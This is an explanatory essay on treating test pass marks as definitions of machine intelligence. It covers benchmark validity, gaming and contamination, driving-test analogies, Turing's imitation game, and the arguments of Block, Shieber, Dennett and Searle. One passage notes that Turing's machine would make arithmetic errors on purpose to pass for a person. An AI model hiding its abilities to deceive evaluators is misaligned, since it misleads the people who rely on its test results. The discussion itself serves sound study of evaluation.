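# Benchmark thresholds as definitions of machine intelligence, and how gaming erodes them

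## What it means to define intelligence by a pass mark

An intelligence threshold is a test result that people treat as the point where a machine counts as intelligent. The best-known example comes from the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In it, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Researchers, companies and forecasters have since named many other thresholds, from winning at chess to scoring well on exam questions, and machines have passed a good number of them. People can agree on a machine's score and still disagree about what they have learned from it, because that depends on what the threshold was for and how the machine passed it.

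### The parts of a test

In Great Britain's driving test, a learner drives on public roads beside an examiner, who writes down faults. Under the government's rules in *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate passes with no more than 15 "driving faults", the mildest kind, and no serious or dangerous ones. The drive is the test, the tally of faults is the score, and the pass mark is the threshold. The government's *Guide to assessment and marking* defines a driving fault as a departure from the standard of "a safe and competent driver". Safe and competent driving is the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score.

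The choice of threshold is often fairly arbitrary. Baughan and Sexton recount in *Driving Tests*, a 2001 study from Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, that officials introduced a limit on minor faults in the driving test in May 1999 and set it so high that fewer than one candidate in 200 failed because of it. The officials meant to tighten the limit if research showed that a stricter one would catch people likely to have accidents, but it is still 15.

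A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a well-known benchmark, GSM8K, into its parts. The construct it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and a system scores when its answer exactly matches the correct one. GSM8K has no built-in pass mark, so someone has to add the claim that a system scoring 90%, for example, can reason.

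Whether they would be right to add it depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusions people draw about the quality being tested. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

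One way to check whether benchmarks measure what their labels claim is to compare how they rank models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should agree more with each other than with those from a benchmark of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested this on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed as strongly across different labels as within the same label. The models may differ mainly in one broad ability. Shared format may also matter more than it should, since in some cases benchmarks with similar designs agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. Either way, a "reasoning" label is poor evidence that a benchmark separates models by their reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that such labels need a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities,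 and therefore which scores should rise and fall together.

Checks of a benchmark's validity can also disagree. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Zhu found no separate statistical factor behind those four. But when Zhu tried to predict each model's score on a work benchmark from its other scores, using several factors worked better than using a single overall index. The gain was modest, also appeared for the other eight benchmarks, and reversed under a different family of prediction methods. It is therefore not enough to ask whether a benchmark is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors state how they mean to interpret a score, and what decision it will inform, before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

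### Five uses of one pass

Suppose a learner called Joan passes her driving test on a Tuesday. What follows depends on which of five jobs the threshold was doing.

A pass mark might be an operational definition, which makes having a property the same as passing a stated procedure. If so, Joan is a competent driver because "competent driver" just means someone who has passed the driving test. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its classic form in 1927, when he wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had already applied a version of it to intelligence in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), where he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition and meant it as a starting point until observation allowed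 a wider one.

An operational definition of competence settles whether someone is competent, but if the test defines competence, nobody can ask whether it is a good test of competence. And if the examiners change the test, they change the concept. Bridgman held that two sets of operations make two concepts, which strictly need two names, although he would let them share a name where their results agreed. When Britain changed its driving test in November 2025, the agency in charge announced in Despatch's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025) that candidates would make three stops instead of four, that emergency stops would come up in one test in seven instead of one in three, and that a candidate might now drive the whole route without step-by-step directions. On the strict view, people who passed in October and people who passed in December have different abilities, which hardly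 anyone would accept. The agency said it made the change to reflect real driving better, which makes sense only if good driving exists outside the test. AI researchers can adopt the strict view unintentionally. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) opens with the complaint that they often report benchmark results as if these were synonymous with general capabilities.

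A more modest claim is that passing the test is sufficient for competence. Some people who have never taken it may also be competent, such as a farmer who has driven on private land for thirty years. Unlike a definition, this claim can be false, and one incompetent driver who passed would refute it. Baughan and Sexton came close to testing it by having 366 candidates take the driving test twice within a few days and withholding the first result until after the second test. Only 64% got the same result both times, and of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

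The examiners were probably not to blame, since pairs of examiners in the same car agreed very well. Baughan and Sexton suspect that many learners take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day, and they show the effect with a small model. In it, a learner's serious faults occur at random (a Poisson process) with a personal average of *m* per test. One serious fault means failure, so a pass strictly proves only that someone drove one route once without a serious fault. The chance of that is e^(−m). A learner who averages one serious fault per test passes 37% of the time, and two tests give her the same result only 53% of the time. In three independent tries, she has about a 75% chance of passing at least once without having improved.

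A pass is still some evidence of ability, and providing that evidence is a third use of a threshold. The evidence is weaker the more often people without the ability would pass. In an invented group of candidates, half are strong drivers who average 0.1 serious faults per test and half are weak drivers who average 1. The strong drivers pass 90% of the time and the weak ones 37%, so 71% of those who pass are strong, up from half of all candidates. If the weak drivers memorise the local test route until they also pass 90% of the time, that share falls back to 50%. A pass then provides no evidence of ability, even though the test, the examiners and the pass mark haven't changed. This loss of evidence is called erosion. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, describes a common way it happens.

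Evidence of ability may also be a weak guide to the outcome people care about. Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents they reported in their first six months of driving. In the raw figures, men with many minor faults had no more accidents than men with few, and for women the link was weak. A relation appeared only after they adjusted for age, mileage and driving in the dark. Drivers with many faults seem to be less safe per mile, but they drive less, both overall and at night.

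A threshold can also serve as a milestone in a forecast. Suppose Joan's brother bets in January that she will pass her driving test by June. If she does, he wins, even if she scrapes through on her fourth attempt. Her pass shows that he was right about the date, but it is a mistake to cite the bet later as proof that Joan drives well. A good milestone is one that nobody can dispute afterwards, so a crude test with a clear result suits this purpose better than a subtle one that leaves people arguing.

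Finally, a threshold may be a condition for a prize, a contract or, in Joan's case, a licence. Once she passes, she may drive alone, however well or badly she drives. Even if her examiner broke the law during the test, an appeal can bring only a refund or a free retest, and the result stands. Benchmarks are acquiring this role in law. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to how the European Union's AI Act identifies general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Once money or legal duties depend on a score, people have reasons to change it that have nothing to do with the ability being tested.

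### Met, gamed or replaced

When people say that a test "has fallen", they may mean that someone met the threshold through ability, that someone met it by gaming, or that the people in charge replaced the test. Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability the testers want to measure. The plainest form is cheating. *Driving Test Cheating Increases* (2026), from the BVRLA, a trade body for vehicle rental and leasing firms, counts 2,844 cases in British theory and practical driving tests in the year to September 2025, including 647 attempts to take the practical test in someone else's place. The total was 47% higher than a year earlier, which the testing agency put down to both better detection and more cheating, according to The Independent's *The bizarre ways learners are cheating on driving tests as cases spike*.

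A test can also be gamed without cheating. Until October 2010 the British authorities published driving test routes online, and any learner could legally practise them. The road safety minister ended this, arguing that learning routes by rote does not teach people to drive safely and independently, as the BBC's *Driving test routes no longer available online* reported. Gaming can even be unintentional. Eriksson and colleagues describe an AI system that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy, but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images.

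Ability and gaming are hard to tell apart when students drill past papers. Suppose two students who want only the grade work through every paper from the last ten years. One comes to know the subject. By the definition above, she has not gamed the exam, because the drilling raised her ability along with her mark. The other memorises the answers, so she has gamed it. Their motives, methods and marks don't distinguish them, but their results on a new paper covering the same syllabus will.

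Until January 2012, Britain published every question on its driving theory test, the exam on the rules of the road. It stopped doing so to keep candidates from learning answers by rote, as the government explained in *Better testing for better drivers* (2012), and a year later it added unpublished questions. In the first quarter of 2013 the pass rate was 52.3%, 7.2 percentage points lower than a year before. *Driving test, theory test and instructor statistics, January to March 2013* linked the drop to these changes. Some earlier candidates therefore probably passed by memorising answers. More than half of candidates still passed, which suggests that many had learned the rules, perhaps from the published questions themselves. The comparison is rough because 17.5% fewer people took the test, and they may have differed from the earlier candidates.

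Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Like a student who has studied past papers, a contaminated model may have memorised the answers or learned the subject. To find out, testers need fresh questions. A held-out test provides these because testers keep its items from the people who build or train the system.

A test can be replaced without having been gamed, though the two are easily confused because gaming so often leads to replacement. If a school scraps an exam because its teachers wrongly suspect pupils of passing it by rote, the threshold is gone even though nobody gamed it. Withdrawing a test therefore does not prove that earlier passes failed to reflect real ability, just as a new question bank in 2012 did not prove this of a particular driver who passed in 2011. Testers also replace tests for reasons unrelated to gaming, as the changes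 of November 2025 show.

A test can also change without anyone rewriting a question. Driving examiners now let candidates follow a sat nav, which is a different task from reading road signs. An AI test similarly depends on the harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and context during the test. A model that fails in January and passes in March in a better harness may not have changed. Zhu therefore used a leaderboard whose operator runs every model in the same harness.

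The last distinction is between meeting a threshold and replacing it. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so alike that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence for this is weak. The researchers add that saturation is not necessarily bad, because if the benchmark was valid, the task may be solved. If a whole class gets full marks in algebra, the teacher can write a harder test to show which pupils are ahead, and their earlier marks still stand. But if she then says that only the harder test ever measured algebra, she is withdrawing a claim about the old one, and it becomes unclear what the pupils' full marks showed.

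## Turing's imitation game and what it set as the test

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), three centuries before anyone built a computer, René Descartes proposed conversation as a way to tell a machine from a person. He granted that a machine might utter words, and might even ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another. But he thought no machine could vary its words to give a fitting answer to whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do. He argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, and that nobody could fit in enough of them to cover everything that comes up in life.

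A machine with a large stock of sentences still fails Descartes' test if it cannot handle a remark that its builder did not foresee. Turing's test relies on the same kind of open conversation, probably not by coincidence. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, uses Turing's personal papers to argue that he likely knew of Descartes' test when he wrote about the imitation game. Abramson thinks both men took good conversation as a nearly certain sign of thinking, though they disagreed about what produces the thinking. Descartes expected every machine to fail, whereas Turing expected that some would eventually pass.

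### The game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opens with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. So he replaces the question with one that is "closely related to it" and easier to state without ambiguity.

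The new question concerns a game for three people: a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. Everyone types so that the players can't be identified by their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can say the same.

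Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He is asking whether some imaginable computer would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

Read literally, Turing's description of the game requires the machine to pass for a woman, and a few scholars read it that way. Most think the machine has to pass for a human of either sex. Later in the paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and on the radio in 1952 he spoke of a machine pretending to be a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, thinks it unlikely, on balance, that Turing wanted a machine to impersonate a woman. On the usual reading, the game is a three-party Turing test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and must say which is the human.

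Turing gives some specimen questions and answers. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621. It also solves a small chess problem in fifteen seconds. Turing chose this range because he wanted questions to cover almost any human pursuit but not physical attributes, so that a machine would not be penalised for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions".

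The sum in Turing's sample dialogue is wrong. The right answer is 105721, and Turing does not mention the error, but he probably planted it. Later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. A machine can therefore raise its score by hiding an ability. The score measures how well the machine passes for a person, which may or may not be a good guide to whether it thinks.

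A longer sample dialogue is the best evidence that it is. The witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, would hardly mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

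Turing likens the imitation game to a viva voce, an oral exam that tests whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A student who has only memorised past papers will struggle when the examiner follows up on every answer, because they can't prepare for questions the examiner makes up on the spot.

### The criterion and the forecast

In Turing's test, the machine does well if interrogators are wrong at least as often in machine games as in man-woman games. Turing gives no figure for the man-woman error rate, which can be found only by running the games. If men deceive interrogators in 40% of games, the machine has to deceive them in at least 40%.

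Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called the man-woman game a "red herring", but Copeland replies that it is part of the scoring. It makes some allowance for gullible interrogators, who would presumably raise both *h* and *m*. The allowance is rough because a man pretending to be a woman and a machine pretending to be a person face different tasks, and one may be much easier than the other.

Several sections later, before answering objections, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game well enough that the average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. That capacity is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the figure he gives for the Manchester computer of the day.

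Turing was predicting how well computers would play by about 2000, and he did not say that playing that well would be enough to count as thinking. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes this prediction from his criterion. The two can easily give different results. If interrogators misidentify a machine in 33% of games, it has reached the level Turing predicted, but it fails his criterion if men deceive interrogators in 40% of games and passes if they do so in 25%. It also falls well short of the standard Abramson uses, which requires that interrogators do no better than chance, because an interrogator guessing blindly would be wrong half the time.

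The "30% rule" derives from Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time by a certain date, and so wrong at least 30% of the time. If we ignore the date and treat 30% as a pass mark, any program that deceives three judges in ten has passed the Turing test. In 2014, people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because it deceived 33% of the judges at a competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* objects that the test itself allows the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges to vary, and that Turing fixed them only for his prediction.

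Even as a reading of the forecast, the rule is incomplete, because the forecast concerns an average interrogator's chances. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that this average interrogator is a statistical abstraction from the judgments of many people. One small panel is a poor way to estimate it. Suppose a program deceives people in 20% of games in the long run. If 30 judges each play it once, independently, there is about a 13% chance that it will deceive at least nine of them, enough to satisfy the rule.

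Most commentators think the forecast failed, since nobody had such a program in 2000. Copeland has replied that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turing next refers to "the end of the century", which leaves little room for a later date. Turing also predicted that by then people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That prediction did better, since by 2000 people in many quarters could at least speak of the possibility.

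Two years later, when the mathematician Max Newman asked him on the radio about a test with "no questions barred", Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites this in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* to reject what she calls the myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. The two estimates are consistent if he never meant 30% after five minutes to count as passing. He may also have grown more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that the paper's poor reception was making him "excessively cautious".

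### Whether Turing was defining thinking

Many readers have taken the game as an operational definition, in which thinking means succeeding at the game. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described it as a definition with the advantage of being operational, and Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French later called it an operational definition too. Turing's text gives this reading some support. He writes that his new questions "replace" the question "Can machines think?", which he calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If that question has no meaning of its own, readers can naturally suppose that the game supplies one. The paper's date also supports this reading, because behaviourism, which explains the mind in terms of behaviour, was then at the height of its influence.

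If thinking were defined as success in the imitation game, anything that failed would not be thinking, but Turing allows that a thinking machine might fail. He raises the objection that machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine would be recognizable as a machine and lose. Turing calls the objection "a very strong one" and replies only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Kabbach compares reading the game as an operational definition of thinking to treating the ability to speak English as necessary for having a faculty of language, which would exclude most of humanity.

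Turing does not abandon the original question as completely as "too meaningless" suggests. Before he turns to the objections, he writes that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", because people will disagree about whether the substitution is appropriate. They would have nothing to disagree about if the game had fixed the meaning of the word "think". A year later, in the BBC lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains", which would be odd if he thought such questions had no content.

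In January 1952, Turing discussed whether machines can think on BBC radio with Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who chaired the discussion (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*). Turing said he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He proposed a test instead, and suggested calling the machines that passed it "Grade A" machines, so as not to beg the question of whether they think. He said that asking whether machines could pass was not the same as asking whether they think, but was "near enough for our present purpose".

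Turing also changed the rules. In the version he discussed with Braithwaite, a jury replaces the single interrogator and must judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man as the witness. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. It may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human, and the jury may ask anything. The jury judges one witness at a time instead of comparing a human and a machine side by side. This version also drops the comparison with the man-woman game and any percentage threshold.

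Turing probably had one idea of thinking in mind and was trying different ways to test for it. On Percy Bridgman's strict view, in which a new procedure makes a new concept, he would have defined thinking twice in two years, which is much harder to believe. It is therefore fairly clear that he did not intend his test as a definition. Others can still adopt it as one, but they cannot claim his authority for doing so.

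### What a pass would mean

Anyone who defines thinking as passing the imitation game must count a machine that passes as thinking, whatever they later discover about how it produced its replies.

Copeland and Abramson attribute a weaker claim to Turing, that passing is sufficient for thinking but failing proves nothing. Copeland compares passing to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, although a person can be alive without doing it. He thinks Turing meant the claim to hold in the actual world, not in every imaginable world. An unthinking machine that passed would refute the claim, and the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle have tried to describe one.

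The philosopher James Moor suggested in 1976 that success in the game is inductive evidence of thinking. If a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have good reason to infer that it was intelligent, but we could withdraw that inference if we later learned, in Moor's example, that a person had been running the machine by remote control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this evidence is stronger when the games are longer, the interrogators more skilful and the repetitions more numerous, and a lucky pass in a single short game adds little. The Encyclopedia calls Turing's test "greatly underspecified" because he never said how much confidence a given success rate should produce.

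Moor's reading of the test as evidence of thinking fits more of what Turing wrote than reading it as a definition does. Passing an oral examination is evidence of understanding but does not define it. Having a jury judge many times also makes sense if any one verdict might be a fluke. Abramson adds that Turing required a thinking machine to be unpredictable even to someone with access to its program. In 1951 Turing wrote that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a structure its teacher had planned would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside it. He apparently let the machine fool the judges but did not want its builder to plan the result in advance. Abramson pieces this condition together from scattered remarks, some of them rather offhand. If this reading is right, a pass is evidence of something beneath the behaviour, and inspecting the program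 could overturn that evidence.

Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, rejects both the definition and Moor's alternative. She starts from Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in which he called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. In the experiment he then described, one man works a "paper machine", a chess program that he carries out with pencil and paper. A second man, a rather poor player, sits in another room and plays against either this machine or a third man, who is also a poor player. The second man may find it hard to tell which he is playing. Turing said that he had done a version of this experiment. The 1950 game extends it from chess moves to questions about anything.

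Proudfoot concludes that for Turing, the interrogator's response is part of what makes a machine intelligent. She argues against Moor that if intelligence depends on observers in this way, passing the test cannot be evidence of an independent fact about the machine.

The 1948 passage doesn't fully support that reading. Turing was writing about the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent, so he may have been making a point about our judgments rather than about intelligence. He also gave the object's properties as much weight as the observer's state of mind. But he returned to the idea in the 1952 discussion, where he said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see only "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". Abramson quotes this remark to support the unpredictability condition, but it supports Proudfoot's reading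 at least as well.

If Proudfoot is right, a machine that passes the test may not stay intelligent. In the 1948 report, Turing imagined two men looking at the same object. One considers it intelligent, but the other does not because he has found out the rules of its behaviour. Suppose a machine passes this year, and over the next few years interrogators learn its habits and start to identify it as a machine. By Proudfoot's account, the machine would have been intelligent and then, at least in part, stopped being so, even though it had not changed. Moor would say that its intelligence stayed the same and that the interrogators have learned how weak their earlier evidence was.

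## Arguments over whether passing would show thinking

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) sorts philosophers into two camps over whether passing Turing's test would show thinking. Those who think a machine could pass without thinking treat intelligence like a cold, which a schoolboy can fake by coughing and complaining because the symptoms don't prove the cause. Those who accept the test treat intelligence like fluent Italian, which he can't fake through an hour's conversation with an Italian because fluency is the ability to hold such a conversation.

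Most of the dispute is about whether passing is sufficient for thinking. Turing conceded that it isn't necessary, but some critics think this concession weakens his case more than he realised.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first strengthens the test by removing the judge, who might be gullible or might reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. To pass the revised test, a machine must be able to give a sensible reply to whatever anyone might type. Block then describes a machine that can do this but is plainly stupid.

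A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who write out all those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what his fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth from one of them. It can go on like this for the full hour, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". His argument is:

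1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is sufficient for intelligence, then every possible machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The look-up machine is possible, and it has the capacity.
3. The look-up machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

Some people would deny that the machine is unintelligent. They might say that we call things intelligent because of what they do, and that Block is giving the word a new meaning. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn Jones's method, we stop taking his games as a sign of intelligence, which suggests that we already care how someone produces a performance.

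Block denies that this reasoning would make every machine's intelligence belong to its programmers. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to her parents. But if the look-up machine makes a pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that conversation.

The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Even much shorter exchanges have too many versions to store. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. An exchange of 500 characters, or about a hundred words, allows 2⁵⁰⁰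 conversations, which is about 10¹⁵⁰. The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one conversation on each atom would take about 10⁷⁰ universes.

Block mentions a smaller design, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so only her words multiply the possibilities. If she types half of the 500 characters, the tree needs about 2²⁵⁰ branches, or 10⁷⁵, which is fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But doubling the exchange to 1,000 characters brings the count back to 10¹⁵⁰.

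Block thinks the size doesn't matter. He argues that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, even physically impossible ones, so a single imaginary counterexample refutes it. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass. It is much weaker against the claim Copeland attributes to Turing, that in the actual world only a thinking thing would pass.

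### Passing as a probabilistic proof

Shieber agrees that an unthinking machine could pass in some imaginable world, but asks what a judge in the real world may conclude. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which one party questions another until a false claim has almost no chance of going undetected.

Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of dots and lines are different, not one network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the two, redraws it with the dots rearranged, and asks Peter which one she picked. If the networks differ, he can work out the answer. If they are the same, he can only guess, and will be right half the time. A guesser has about one chance in a million of getting twenty answers right in a row, so after twenty correct answers Victoria can be confident that Peter's claim is true.

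Shieber's argument about Turing's test has a similar form:

1. If a machine replies sensibly in most of a large random sample of tests, it can almost certainly do so in at least half of all possible tests of that length.
2. To do this from memory alone, it would need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the test.
3. For tests longer than about a minute, the universe doesn't have room for that much storage.
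4. So a machine that keeps passing is almost certainly not relying on memorised replies alone.

A machine that can handle less than half of all possible tests is unlikely to do well on even a modest random sample of them. The chance that it will handle more than three-quarters of *k* random tests is below e^(−k/16), a bound of about one in 500 for 100 tests and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

To find the limit on storage, Shieber assumes that the smallest space that could hold one bit is a cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across. By his rounded-up estimate, the accessible universe could then hold 10²⁰⁰ bits. The memorised conversations would exceed that capacity at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can speak in under a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the maximum conversation length would rise only to about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of talk.

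Block could reply that real judges do not choose their questions at random from everything a person might say. Many will ask where the witness lives or what she did at the weekend. A machine with stored replies to common questions could do well against these judges but badly on a random sample. Shieber points out that a judge who learns from earlier tests can expose a weak machine faster than random questions would, but this assumes the judge is trying to expose it. A lazy judge may ask only about topics the builders prepared for.

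Block had already suggested a machine that would exploit this. People misread questions, lose concentration and get bored, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people doesn't need a perfect reply to everything. It might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with some conversational tricks. Shieber's arithmetic rules out memorisation alone but not this hybrid. He says he has answered Block's argument but has not shown that passing is sufficient for intelligence.

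Block's argument also partly succeeds. He wanted to show that a definition of intelligence must include some condition on how a machine works inside, and requiring it to pass without an enormous memory is such a condition. Shieber accepts the condition and adds that a long enough series of tests can show that a machine meets it. These positions are compatible. Block is right that the word "intelligent" implies something about a machine's inner workings, but a judge can sometimes rule out a stupid mechanism without opening the machine, as Shieber argues.

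The proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads a transcript can't tell whether the judge kept to topics that the machine's builders had prepared for. Shieber compares such a transcript to a "cooked demo". Two passes aren't always better evidence than one, either. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes two tests at once and sends each judge's remarks to the other, much as Jones does with his chess moves. Both judges are then talking to an intelligent person, but the program adds nothing of its own.

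### Dennett's great city

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and, as Shieber quotes him, defied anyone to improve on it. To show how a short test can be a good one, he made up a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and have a certain French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a city that has them all without trying to pass will almost certainly have much else, so the test is a quick way to tell whether a city is great.

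It is also easy to game. Dennett noted that a small town in Montana could get onto his list by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. He thought Turing's test was much harder to cheat, for roughly these reasons:

1. In an unrestricted test, the judge may ask about anything and follow up on any answer.
2. Tricks work only for questions that the builders foresaw.
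3. Nobody can foresee more than a tiny share of the questions.
4. So a machine that passes almost certainly has the many abilities that its answers seem to show.

The argument depends on the questioning being unrestricted. If a judge has to keep to one topic, or chats politely for five minutes, the program's builders can foresee much of the conversation. This is one reason Shieber was so critical of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs, in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993). Dennett himself stressed that the test is strong only when judges use the freedom it gives them.

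The claim that tricks work only for foreseen questions was easier to defend in 1985 than it is now. Dennett was thinking of tricks that programmers write by hand. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, but the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can handle questions its builders never thought of. His argument gives good reason to think that such a model has something more general than a list of replies. It is harder to say whether that is enough for thinking, and some philosophers believe that no program could be enough.

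### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, none of which he can read. He also has a set of rules in English for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside send in more characters, and he follows the rules and sends characters back. Without his knowing it, some of the characters tell a story, others ask questions about it, and his own characters answer them. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument is:

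1. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a program by hand and produce answers as good as a native speaker's.
2. That person would not understand Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not sufficient for understanding, and neither is giving answers that pass Turing's test.

Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. Block's objection applies to a machine whose processing is trivially simple, and he thinks some symbol-manipulating machines could be intelligent. Searle's objection applies to every program, however sophisticated. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, but he denies that anything could think just because it runs the right program.

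According to the best-known reply, the systems reply, the man in the room indeed doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rules, the stored characters and his scratch paper. In the same way, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single nerve cell in the speaker's brain does.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. His opponents may say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He accuses his opponents of begging the question, because their only reason to believe that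 a second system understands is that the man's answers would pass the Turing test.

The example makes it vivid that the man understands nothing, but it leaves open whether anything else does, even if he memorises the rules. Searle reasons that if the man doesn't understand, no part of him can, but a part of a person can do things that the person can't. A person's liver, for example, regulates blood sugar, which the person wouldn't know how to do. The charge of begging the question also applies to both sides. Defenders of the systems reply assume that good enough answers show understanding somewhere, and Searle assumes that there is none beyond what the man himself is aware of.

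Another reply is that we can tell whether other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour. Searle says that this misses the point, because he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. But he concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person across a wide range of situations, it would be rational and even "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Searle thus accepts behaviour as evidence of thinking, much as Moor does, but he thinks that discovering the robot was only running a program would always outweigh that evidence.

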